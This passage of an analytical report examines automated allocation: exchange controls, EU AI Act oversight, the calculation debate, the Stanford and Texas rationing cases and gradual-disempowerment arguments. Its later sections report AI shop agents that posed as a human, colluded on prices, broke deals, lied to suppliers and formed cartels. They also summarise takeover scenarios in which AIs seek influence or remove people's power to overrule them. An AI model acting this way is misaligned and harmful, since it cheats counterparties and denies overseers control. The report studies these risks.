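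Exchanges earn fees from the firms they supervise, which gives them a reason to be lenient, but they also lose business if traders stop trusting their prices. The industry's argument is persuasive for numerical limits, which have to change with the market, but much weaker for duties to test programs, identify orders and keep records, which do not depend on any particular technology.

### Where the AI Act applies

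The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rules on human oversight, but they cover few of the systems in commodity markets. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop it safely. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

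The high-risk list includes AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity because a failure could endanger lives, according to the European Commission. The Act gives water pressure monitoring as an example. Draft guidelines set a narrow test, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a commentary by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald. Among other conditions, the supplier must intend the system to be used as a safety component. A water company's AI that detects dangerous pressure could qualify, but its AI for buying cheap electricity probably would not. Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system, because classification depends on its intended purpose, according to the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas.

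The high-risk list does not include trading programs, fuel pricing or stock ordering, though ESMA notes that the list is subject to annual review. Article 14 may therefore not apply to a program that decides how much food reaches an island's only shop, even though an error could leave the islanders without basic goods. Some ordering programs fall outside the Act altogether because they only follow fixed rules written by people, and so are not AI systems.

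These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (Cooley, 2026). The new date for infrastructure systems is 2 December 2027. For AI built into products covered by EU safety laws, it is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### Price limits and trading halts

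A person who supervises a trading program may be too slow to prevent damage. If a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second and its supervisor needs ten seconds to notice and use the kill function, the program will send 10,000 orders before it stops. An exchange can react faster because its matching program checks each trade before completing it.

One such check is a daily price limit. Suppose a corn contract for 5,000 bushels settled yesterday at $4.40 a bushel, and the exchange allows a move of 30 cents either way. Today's trades must be priced between $4.10 and $4.70, so a trader who held a contract at yesterday's settlement can lose at most $1,500 on it today. If news of a drought makes corn worth $4.90, buyers bid $4.70 and find almost no sellers. If the contract settles at $4.70, the next day's range is $4.40 to $5.00, and trading can resume at $4.90.

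The delay gives traders time to raise cash and check their programs. But a miller who needs to buy that day cannot, and the displayed price is wrong until the next morning. Traders who fear being trapped may also rush to trade before the price reaches the limit, which makes it reach the limit sooner.

A trading halt is shorter, lasting perhaps two minutes. If the price moves too far within a set time, the exchange stops matching orders and then restarts. People can use the pause to cancel mistaken orders, and buyers who had withdrawn can return. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires European exchanges to have their own kill function, so that they can cancel a member's orders if, for example, the member is technically unable to do so. They must also be able to cancel completed trades if their volatility controls malfunction.

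Trading halts work best when a price has moved because of an error or a brief shortage of buyers. They cannot fix a real shortage. In April 2020, the price of US crude oil fell below zero despite more than 30 two-minute pauses, because the pauses could not add storage space.

Price limits and halts still involve human judgement, but exchange staff exercise it in advance. They decide while markets are calm how large a price move is too large, and a program applies their decision when there is no time for people to deliberate.

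### Approving an algorithm in advance

Regulators go further with Europe's electricity auction, where they must approve the method for calculating prices before the exchanges may use it. On 21 July 2026 the exchanges asked ACER to approve several changes, according to VERT, Lithuania's energy regulator. One would let auctions held during the day use the detailed grid limits that the day-ahead auction already uses in much of Europe. Another would change the deadline for publishing day-ahead results. Anyone could comment until 31 August, and ACER has until January to decide.

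Under this model, outsiders can challenge the objective function and the treatment of different orders before either affects a price. Trading firms, by contrast, have a duty to control their programs, but not to give them goals that benefit anyone else. A firm may run a program that maximises profit as long as the program stays within its limits and does not manipulate or disrupt the market.

Advance approval suits the auction because there is one algorithm, it changes rarely, and the exchanges have little reason to keep the method secret. It would not suit trading firms, because if each of the 671 firms that have notified ACER changed one program a month, regulators would receive more than 8,000 applications a year. If each approval took six months, a firm could not correct a fault quickly. Approval also can prevent only some breakdowns. The auction that partly failed in June 2024 used an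 approved method, but a software upgrade at one exchange caused the failure.

Advance approval therefore makes most sense for systems that everyone in a market has to use, while firm-level duties suit programs that compete with one another. Private price assessments, such as those used for crude oil, fall between these two kinds of system.

### Harm from programs that obey the rules

All four sets of rules focus mainly on one firm, one exchange or one product at a time. Suppose 20 firms each limit their program to selling 100 contracts a minute, in a market that can absorb 500 a minute without a sharp fall. Each program passes its firm's tests. If the same headline makes every program sell as fast as its limit allows, together they offer 2,000 contracts a minute and the price falls sharply, though no firm has exceeded its limit.

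EU rules partly address this by requiring a firm to test whether its program keeps working in a stressed market. But the firm has to guess how its rivals' programs will behave, since their designs are secret. An exchange can halt its own market when combined selling becomes extreme, but that does not address slower harm. If several programs that control batteries independently learn to hold back power, prices may stay high for months without a sudden move that would trigger a halt.

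It may also be hard to hold anyone responsible. REMIT prohibits securing an artificial price, whether one person does it or several "acting in collaboration". If no single program has much influence and the programs' owners never cooperated, a regulator may struggle to show that any owner broke this rule. Fuel pricing raises the same difficulty under competition law, as California's AB 325 shows. Stock ordering is supervised even less, since a retailer whose program sends very uneven orders to a supplier breaks none of the four sets of rules.

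ACER is better placed than most regulators to detect such patterns because it collects more than 80 million trading records a day from across Europe. Once those records identify algorithms, its analysts could look for groups of programs that repeatedly buy or sell together, though they would still need the firms' help to find out why.

The industry has a reasonable argument against closing the gap by giving each firm more duties. Suppose new rules cost every firm €500,000 a year. A firm that trades a million contracts a year would pay 50 cents per contract, while one that trades 20,000 would pay €25. The smaller firm may leave the market or buy a standard program from a large vendor. The market would then have fewer and more similar programs, which could make them more likely to all sell at once.

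Joint tests would deal with the problem more directly. EU rules already let firms use a test environment provided by an exchange. An exchange could run many members' programs together, expose them to a sudden price fall or a false headline, and measure the combined effect without showing any firm another's code. Such a test would miss events that nobody thought to simulate, and programs that also trade elsewhere might behave differently in live trading. But it could reveal a dangerous combination before it occurred in the market, which no firm can do by testing only its own program.

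## Who should decide how scarce goods are shared out?

Suppose a reservoir holds 100 units of water. A farm will pay 8 a unit for up to 80 units, and a village will pay 5 a unit for up to 60. A program that maximises total payment gives the farm 80 units and the village 20. If the program counts the village's payments double, each unit is worth 10 from the village and 8 from the farm, so the village gets 60 units and the farm 40.

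| Rule | Farm | Village | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise payment | 80 | 20 | 740 |
| Guarantee the village 30, then maximise payment | 70 | 30 | 710 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 650 |
| Count the village's payments double | 40 | 60 | 620 |

A program that calculates every row exactly still cannot determine which rule is right. The village may offer less because it needs the extra water less or because its people are poor, and its bid would look the same either way. Choosing to maximise payment is also a value judgement, because counting every euro equally gives more weight to people with more money.

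Small changes in a weight can also have large effects. The village gets 20 units of water at any weight below 1.6 and 60 at any weight above it, so an official who raises the weight from 1.5 to 1.7 moves 40 more units to the village. A guarantee of 30 units is easier to debate, because villagers can see what they would get and everyone can see that it costs 30 in payments.

### The calculation debate

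Economists have debated for a century whether a government could make such decisions for a whole economy. Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, argued that it could not do so rationally. If the state owns every mine, machine and power station, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. An official choosing between damming a river for electricity and extending a coal mine then has no common unit for comparing their costs. Mises accepted that people could still trade consumer goods, such as cigars for cigarettes. He treated the rule for sharing out those goods, whether by need, merit or equal portions, as a secondary matter for the state to settle.

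The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeds supply and lowering it when demand falls short. In the water example, the board might start at 4 a unit. The farm and village together ask for 140 units, so the board raises the price. At 6 only the farm buys, leaving 20 units over, so the board lowers the price to 5. The farm then takes 80 units and the village will take the rest. The board has found the allocation that maximises payment without knowing in advance what either side would pay.

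The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found another way to get prices without a market. In the late 1930s he developed linear programming to plan production in a factory, and he later called its shadow prices "objectively determined valuations". Kantorovich (1975), in *Mathematics in Economics*, hoped they would let local managers judge their decisions from the point of view of the whole economy.

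This is a good answer to Mises's claim that production goods cannot have meaningful values without a market. But the valuations are objective only after somebody has chosen what the program should maximise. If it maximises payment, one more unit of water would go to the village and be worth 5, but if it gives the village double weight, the extra unit would go to the farm and be worth 8.

Both methods face Hayek's objection that no planner could collect knowledge scattered among millions of people. Statistics are a poor substitute because they omit details such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. In 1940 Hayek also questioned the incentives in Lange's scheme, according to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises. Factory managers might cheat, and checking their figures would take an enormous bureaucracy.

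### What computing power solves

Lange returned to the debate about thirty years after his first reply. He wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second, and asked, "so what's the trouble?" But he conceded that some economic processes were too complex for any computer and that actual sales would have to confirm forecasts of consumer demand.

Computers have since removed much of that first difficulty. Europe's electricity auction solves a huge allocation problem every day, and Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a blog post hostile to planning, likens such auctions in the United States to Lange's scheme. The comparison is fair, but the auctions still rely on power station owners and buyers to supply the bids, and these bidders make or lose money according to how well they know their own costs and needs.

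Without such payments, people have a reason to exaggerate. If a planner gives free water to whoever reports the highest value, the village will claim 9 a unit and the farm will then claim 12. Economists have designed charges that remove this incentive by making each participant pay for the loss its report imposes on the others. If both report honestly, the farm gets 80 units and the village gets 20. The village would have had 60 without the farm, so the farm pays for the 40 lost units at 5 each, or 200. The village pays nothing, because the farm does not want the other 20 units. If the village falsely claims 9, it gains 40 units worth 200 to it but must pay 320 for the farm's loss.

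This method can fail if participants collude, and it misses any knowledge that people cannot express as a number. It also leaves the village with 20 units, so the result may be unfair even if everyone gives honest information.

Kantorovich had good reason to defend planning, but he acknowledged both problems in his 1975 lecture. He said that data often contained considerable errors or did not exist, and that success depended on giving people a personal interest in reporting correctly. He also found consumers' preferences harder to model than industrial production, which made it harder to choose an objective.

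### Does AI change the argument?

*Financial Times* commentator Martin Sandbu argued in August 2026 that AI could make a socialist planned economy realistic for the first time, according to an extract in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). Streetwise Professor quotes him as saying that AI might predict "who wants, needs or can produce what at what cost" better than prices can summarise it.

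Streetwise Professor replies that AI would learn much of this from market transactions, which would stop if AI allocated the goods instead. That is a serious problem for a planner who abolishes markets, but much less so for one who, like Lange, lets people buy consumer goods freely and watches what they choose. Some AI developers side with Hayek. The AI company Thinking Machines wrote that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting" and privately held, in a passage from the *Wall Street Journal* that Cafe Hayek (2026) reproduces.

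The most careful case that AI favours central control concerns firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a headquarters with N branches. If AI can record what branch managers know, headquarters can own the branches and coordinate them without losing that knowledge. For identical branches, central ownership is certain to produce more in total if

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

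Here λ is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters coordinates the branches, α is the share of the effort's uncoordinated value that a manager could achieve alone, and K is the number of branches headquarters can track. With 100 branches and α at 0.2, λ has to exceed 2.4 if headquarters can track only 50 branches, but only 1.2 if AI lets it track all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to Walmart, where central managers took over decisions about what each shop stocks. But Walmart buys from suppliers at market prices and can compare its costs with those of rivals. Mises made the same point earlier about state-owned firms, which he thought could calculate only because a market surrounded them. Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI could also move decisions away from the centre. Headquarters often holds much of the expertise, and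 a café owner who could get it from AI might no longer need the franchise. He also doubts that a model of firms supports sweeping conclusions about command economies.

A simulation makes the case for planning over markets look much stronger than the evidence justifies. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) examines a program that compares a planner with two kinds of market in invented economies of 150 sectors. On a scale where lower is better, the planner averaged 0.10, the ordinary market 0.31 and an improved market 0.27. In a fuel shortage, the planner also left far less essential demand unmet. But under the market, about 41% of sectors in a typical simulated economy had no firm to supply them, and the program assumed that the planner never violated people's rights. Fernández Salguero concludes that the result does not show that planning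 is better, and that the program did not properly test whether people would report honestly.

AI may therefore weaken Hayek's objection where sensors and sales records capture local knowledge, but it does not determine what the economy's goals should be. Some socialists reject the idea that an economy should have a single goal. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* discusses Aaron Benanav's proposal for a "multi-criterial economy", which would pursue several goals at once. Somebody would still have to decide how much of one goal to give up for another.

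### Vaccines at Stanford

In December 2020, Stanford's university hospital in California had about 5,000 doses in its first batch of Covid vaccine, for a much larger staff. It ranked employees with a formula that gave points for age, infection rates in their job and department, and priority under state guidance. ProPublica reported at the time that only seven of more than 1,300 residents (doctors in training) were in the first group, although many residents treated Covid patients. Some staff who worked from home were ahead of them.

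The algorithm that hospital leaders blamed was a simple scoring rule that a committee had chosen, with nothing learned from data. The formula contained no explicit instruction to put residents last, but they lost points because most were young, and they had no fixed location for it to use because they rotated between departments.

The residents protested against the result in the hospital, and managers apologised and changed the plan within days. The protest worked because the residents could see who was getting vaccinated, worked in the same building as the people in charge, and still had time to get a dose. A cleaner employed by an outside contractor might have had the same complaint but much less influence.

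### Power cuts in Texas

Texas had far less time on 15 February 2021, when a winter storm shut down power stations and gas wells. The grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles a second, stayed below 59.4 for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, many more power stations could have disconnected automatically and blacked out most of the state, according to a joint inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards. ERCOT, the grid operator, ordered power cuts that reached 20,000 MW.

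A formula divided the cuts among local utilities according to their past peak demand, so a utility with a quarter of that demand had to cut 5,000 MW. ERCOT's rules set the formula, under the supervision of a state commission. Each utility then chose which lines to disconnect and tried to spare those that served hospitals and other critical sites.

The cuts were so large that many utilities had too few other lines left to rotate the outages. Some households went without power for days, while people who happened to share a line with a hospital kept theirs. Utilities also cut power to gas facilities that had not registered as critical, which left power stations with even less fuel. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm as a whole.

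Nobody could have appealed in those four minutes, and suing afterwards was difficult too. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which shields state bodies from many lawsuits. Political pressure was more effective. In 2021 the legislature ordered officials to identify the gas facilities that power stations depend on, so that utilities could avoid cutting off electricity to those facilities again.

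### What makes a rule acceptable?

There are at least five reasons people might accept a rule that leaves them without water, power or medicine. Having to decide quickly limits all of them, but some of the work each requires can be done before or after the emergency.

| Ground | Before a power cut | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Estimate the harm of cutting each area | Choose the least harmful cut | Compare the estimates with what happened |
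| Consent | Let elected representatives approve the rule | Too late | Let them change it |
| Equal treatment | Apply the same criteria to every area | Rotate the cuts | Publish the hours each area lost |
| Reasons | Publish the rule in plain language | Tell people why and for how long | Explain individual cases |
| Appeal | Let people challenge their classification | Allow only urgent medical exceptions | Correct errors and pay compensation |

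Efficiency is the easiest criterion to automate, but it is a bad one by itself. Suppose a power cut costs one district €2,000 an hour in lost business and another €10,000. A program that minimises this loss will cut off the first district every time, which is likely to be the poorer one. Counting danger to health would improve the objective, but the same people could still lose power in every shortage unless there is also a limit on how often the program can cut them off.

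Consent is harder to obtain when people can't go elsewhere. A shopper who dislikes a supermarket's ordering program can usually go to another shop, but a household can't choose another grid. Knowledge Problem's *An attempt to remedy the consequences of a distortionary policy* makes a similar point about the regional operators of US electricity markets: they have no competitors, so the rules on who takes part, and on what terms, have to substitute for competition. This difference in choice is a strong reason to let prices and private firms allocate most goods in ordinary times, and to have a publicly accountable body set the rule when a necessity runs short and people have no alternative. Because a majority could still vote to put all the cuts on a minority, the rule must also treat people equally.

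In a power shortage, equal treatment can mean cutting everyone's power for the same number of hours, or showing the same concern for everyone's needs. Two hours without electricity are a nuisance in most homes but can kill someone who depends on a breathing machine. A rule can combine both kinds of equality by protecting people with urgent medical needs and then rotating cuts, or drawing lots, among everyone else.

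Reasons matter partly because they let people appeal. Stanford's residents had nothing to dispute when told only that the algorithm had ranked them low. If they had been told that they lost points because they had no fixed department, they would have known exactly what to correct. But an explanation is of little use if nobody has the power to change the result.

Appeals against power cuts are most useful beforehand, because a later appeal cannot restore the lost hours of electricity. A patient who uses a breathing machine should be able to join the protected list in the summer and challenge a refusal before winter. There is more time for appeals over vaccines and water. An office could hold back 2% of the supply for successful appeals, though everyone else would then wait slightly longer.

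### Rules or discretion?

An official who decides case by case in a crisis may favour friends, voters or whoever contacts them first. This is a reason to let a formula decide who goes without, even though that may seem inhumane. As with an exchange's price limits, people can debate a rule calmly in advance and a program can apply it within seconds, to the powerful as well as everyone else. If nobody knows whose district the next storm will hit, people also have a reason to choose a rule they could accept whether or not their own is hit.

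That last advantage disappears when people already know how a rule would affect them. The same farm and village will face every drought, so each can work out which weight suits it. Fixed rules also repeat the oversights of the people who wrote them, as happened at Stanford and in Texas. Co-op's managers, by contrast, used their discretion to look after the island shops.

Still, discretion works best as a narrow exception. An official could be allowed to protect a site the rule had missed, but would have to record the reason and the name of whoever lost electricity instead. An outside body would review each exception within weeks.

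The people who write a rule can also find many oversights easily, before anyone gets hurt, by running it on real records and publishing who would lose. Stanford could have counted the people on its list by job title and seen that almost none were residents. Texas utilities could have compared the lines they planned to cut with a map of the gas network.

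## Could people gradually lose control of an automated economy?

People can improve a rule for sharing out water or electricity only while they can still change the systems that apply it. Some writers argue that people could gradually lose this power over the whole economy, without any program seizing it, because each step would look like good business at the time. Delegation alone is not a loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change objectives, rules and authority. On its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it.

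### The argument

The case for gradual loss of control has four premises:

1. Competition rewards firms that hand decisions to automated systems.
2. Automated firms come to trade mainly with one another, so what they produce depends less on people's work and spending.
3. Owners, courts and governments fail to correct this, because they cannot follow what the firms are doing or have too little reason to act.
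4. People come to rely on the firms so heavily that shutting them down would cost too much.

The second premise comes mainly from Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016). Alexander imagines a battery maker that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots. An automated fund then buys the company, which ends up selling batteries only for lorries that carry raw materials between other automated firms. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) calls such a network a "production web" and describes the competitive pressure that creates it. In Critch's story, people first get many cheap goods, but the firms eventually use up farmland and drinking water that people need but machines do not.

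Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) explains how the economy's goals could drift. Trial and error works better for goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, than for what people actually want, such as preventing crime. As software gets better at meeting measurable goals, it could reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument to culture and government. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this reason weakens as AI replaces people in those roles.

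Writers disagree mainly about whether the software would have to be faulty for people to lose control. Christiano describes what could happen if developers fail to make AI systems try to do what their users intend. Some systems might then seek influence for themselves and behave well until a crisis, so people could lose control in a sudden collapse. Critch and Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on competition, which they think can move the economy away from human interests even if each system does what its owner asks. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that competition is not necessary either, because a single AI working for human welfare could have reason to remove people's power to overrule it. Alexander was the most doubtful of these writers and expected superintelligent AI to arrive before such an economy could form.

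### Does delegation always pay?

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind, but whether they do depends on how good the software is. Suppose a buyer's review costs €2 an order, and one order in 100 contains an error that would cost €300. If the buyer catches every error, review saves an average of €3 an order, which is more than it costs. If better software cuts errors to one in 200, review saves only €1.50 an order, and the firm does better without it.

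A firm may also drop a review whose total benefit still exceeds its cost. Suppose a supplier bears €200 of each €300 loss, and the firm counts only its own €100. Even with one error in 100 orders, reviewing an order costs the firm €2 and saves it an average of €1, although the firm and supplier together save €3.

Companies do not always earn more today by automating fully. The spare parts chain described earlier earned more when merchants could adjust the program's forecasts. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete first with teams of people and AI, and only later with autonomous agents. Law can also remove the advantage of dropping oversight. EU rules require the firms they cover to monitor their trading programs, so those firms cannot lawfully save money by leaving a program unwatched, although a firm outside the EU might.

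### Shops run by language models

Trials in which language-model agents ran small businesses show how quickly the software is improving. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI testing company, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. The agent could search the web, keep notes, message customers and set prices.

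Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point the agent claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

In the second phase, Anthropic used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, added software to keep track of customers, and opened sites in New York and London. Anthropic reported that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the agents still made legal errors and people could still manipulate them. Because the models, tools and locations all changed, the trial does not show which change made the shops profitable.

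The agents also needed people for physical work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven office vending machines whose agents chose the products, prices and suppliers but could pay Andon Labs to restock the machines. A fair comparison with a human shopkeeper should include the cost of restocking and of running the model.

Andon Labs also tests agents in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which they run a vending machine for a year. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day, and its score is its final bank balance, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. Suppliers may try to cheat the agents or fail to deliver, and the score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

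In a competitive version of the vending simulation from summer 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began coordinating prices once they learned they would compete on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

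Unlike the sellers in most of the pricing experiments described earlier, these agents made explicit agreements, which would be illegal between real competitors. They often broke their agreements, but other models may keep them. According to Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 performed worse than expected in Vending-Bench but formed price-fixing cartels in most runs.

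The competition also illustrates Christiano's point about measurable goals. A bank balance includes honest and dishonest income alike, so an owner who compared only balances would choose Claude Opus 5. In a real market, cheated suppliers might refuse to deal with it again or sue its owner, and a one-year simulation may not capture the full resulting losses.

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) lists collusion, lying, poor long-term planning and susceptibility to manipulation among the problems that the deployments revealed. The early losses in San Francisco are a poor guide to what agents can do now, but running a vending machine at a profit is still far easier than running a steelworks without people.

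### Does demand still come from people?

Firms already trade heavily with one another. A steelworks may never sell to a household, but it sells to a carmaker that does. People would lose control of production only if many of these supply chains no longer ended with a human buyer.

Alexander describes one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. Suppose each robot mines enough ore for 12 tonnes of steel before it wears out, and building a new robot takes 10 tonnes. A hundred robots then yield enough steel for 120 new ones, and the two companies can grow without selling anything to a person. If a robot takes 13 tonnes, the hundred robots yield only about 92 replacements, and the companies need outside money to survive. Real companies in this position would also have to produce their own energy, spare parts and computer chips, or sell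 something to buy them.

Alexander doubts that such loops would form except by accident, because people finance the first companies and have no reason to pay for a loop that gives them nothing. His example of an accident, in which two pricing programs raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million, is weak evidence that robot and steel companies could form one. The programs only had to change listed prices, whereas the companies would have to keep obtaining materials.

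Alexander also worries that goals could drift along a long supply chain. If each of 100 layers of firms serves the next with 99% accuracy, and the errors multiply, only about 37% of the original purpose survives. Firms can correct the drift if customers' complaints travel back up the chain. Errors would build up most where no customer could see them.

People could also lose influence while getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output. Suppose consumer spending grows by 3% a year while all other spending, mostly by automated firms on their own expansion, grows by 10%. After 20 years, people spend 81% more, but their share of total spending has fallen to about 39%. This may do little harm if they can still buy what they need. It becomes dangerous if automated firms outbid them for land or energy, whose supply is hard to expand.

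In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold goods for the company's employees without asking the employees to approve any deal. Trade between agents can therefore still serve people, as long as the agents act on their owners' wishes and the owners receive the goods.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people would keep their economic power even without wages. They would still own the capital, AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. Competition would not force anyone to let software own property, because a program can compete just as well when its profits go to a human owner.

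This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it does little to reassure people who own no capital. The essay itself predicts that wealth will become highly concentrated. Owning capital may not be enough to keep control, either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

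### Can owners, courts and governments still step in?

A company's board can normally replace its software, but it needs to know when. In Critch's story, overwhelmed board members cannot tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that honest AI advisers would warn them, and that the few people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies would then have strong reasons to cooperate. The essay guesses that everyone losing power despite well-designed AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

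A warning is not enough if each firm still gains by ignoring it. Suppose two firms each earn €5 million a year if both let their boards review major decisions, and €3 million if neither does. If only one drops the reviews, it earns €8 million and the other earns €1 million. Each firm earns more by dropping the reviews whatever the other does, although both earn more if they both keep them than if neither does. Repeated dealings can lead both firms to keep the reviews, just as they can keep fuel prices high, if each firm quickly notices when the other drops them. Otherwise a government may have to require the reviews at both firms.

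Critch doesn't expect courts to help much, because US competition law focuses on harm to consumers and the automated firms sell cheap goods. But competition law is only one branch of law, and a court can stop a factory from poisoning a river, for example, without evidence of high prices.

Governments can still act quickly against automated firms, as Germany did with its noon rule for fuel prices. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for companies run by AI, responds to fears of disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

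Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue but doubt that governments would remain as responsive. They draw a comparison with states that live on oil income and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a change in how the state earns its money.

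International competition is a bigger obstacle. In one version of Critch's story, countries with loose rules attract automated firms and grow faster, until stricter countries relax their own rules or lose importance. A country could still keep control of some things on its own, such as how its supermarkets ration food in a shortage, because a supermarket cannot move its customers abroad.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual loss of control include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it. People may protest, form political movements or refuse to use the technology, and many past trends have reversed. This is a good reason to doubt that the loss of control is inevitable. But resistance can come too late or fail, and Jedlička warns that the conflict could be very disruptive.

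### When would stopping cost too much?

Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that people could not undo delegation on a huge scale, such as to 100 billion AI workers. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop them from trying to take it back. People can be left with no other way to get the work done even if the software never resists.

Suppose automated firms deliver all of a country's food, stocks last two weeks, and people would need 12 weeks to restore deliveries by hand. The government might have the legal right to switch off all the software at once, but doing so would cause hunger. But it could replace the software at one firm at a time while the others kept delivering. Dependence on automation is therefore less dangerous if a country does not depend on any single program.

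Replacing software one firm at a time would not help if many systems failed together. Christiano thinks such failures are most likely during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when one failure sets off others. The food companies that lost their systems in 2025 could cope partly because other companies kept trading.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that society can wait and respond as problems appear, because people will understand them better by then. But on Christiano's account, there may be no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. If people fix small failures well, there may also be no medium-sized failure to warn them before one they cannot recover from. Waiting is reasonable for problems that people can still reverse later, so it matters whether anyone is measuring their ability to reverse them.

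### Signs that control is slipping

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures for tracking people's influence. The table lists some of them, along with others based on evidence about markets and supply chains.

| Sign | Available figures |
|---|---|
| People earn and spend a smaller share of national income | Regular national statistics |
| AI systems spend more money without supervision | Proposed by Kulveit and colleagues as a new measure |
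| Programs place a larger share of orders | Figures for some markets, such as EPEX SPOT and CME's futures exchanges |
| People can reverse fewer decisions | Records of trading halts and overrides, which do not give the share directly |
| Returning to manual work takes longer | Recovery times from real outages at a few companies |
| More firms depend on the same supplier | Partial, since vendors such as Kalibrate keep customer lists confidential |

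The first three signs can be misleading. Wages could fall as a share of income while people kept control through ownership and taxes, and a program that places every order may still follow limits that people can change. The other three better indicate whether people could take back control if they wanted to, which is what matters.

To measure how many decisions people can reverse, a firm has to compare the time it needs to notice and cancel a decision with the time before the decision becomes final. It should also weight decisions by value. Suppose a company's software makes a million decisions a day, worth €10 million in total, and staff can cancel all but 1,000 of them in time. If those 1,000 account for €6 million, 0.1% of decisions are irreversible by number but 60% by value. Some of those decisions would have been just as final if a person had made them, so the firm should also test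 how quickly it can change the program's next decision.

Counting suppliers can hide how much a market depends on a single AI model. A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squared market shares. For ten software vendors with 10% of the market each, it is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. But if eight of them build their products on the same AI model and the other two each use a different one, the figure for models is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, which is as concentrated as a market with about 1.5 equal suppliers. In energy trading, the EU's coming requirement to identify algorithms in trade reports should make some of this dependence easier to detect.

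Recovery times are most useful when people measure them before a real failure. A food company whose buyers practise ordering by hand could also record how long they take to restore normal deliveries. Regulators could then compare that time with how long stocks would last. If stocks would run out first, people no longer have a safe way to switch the software off.
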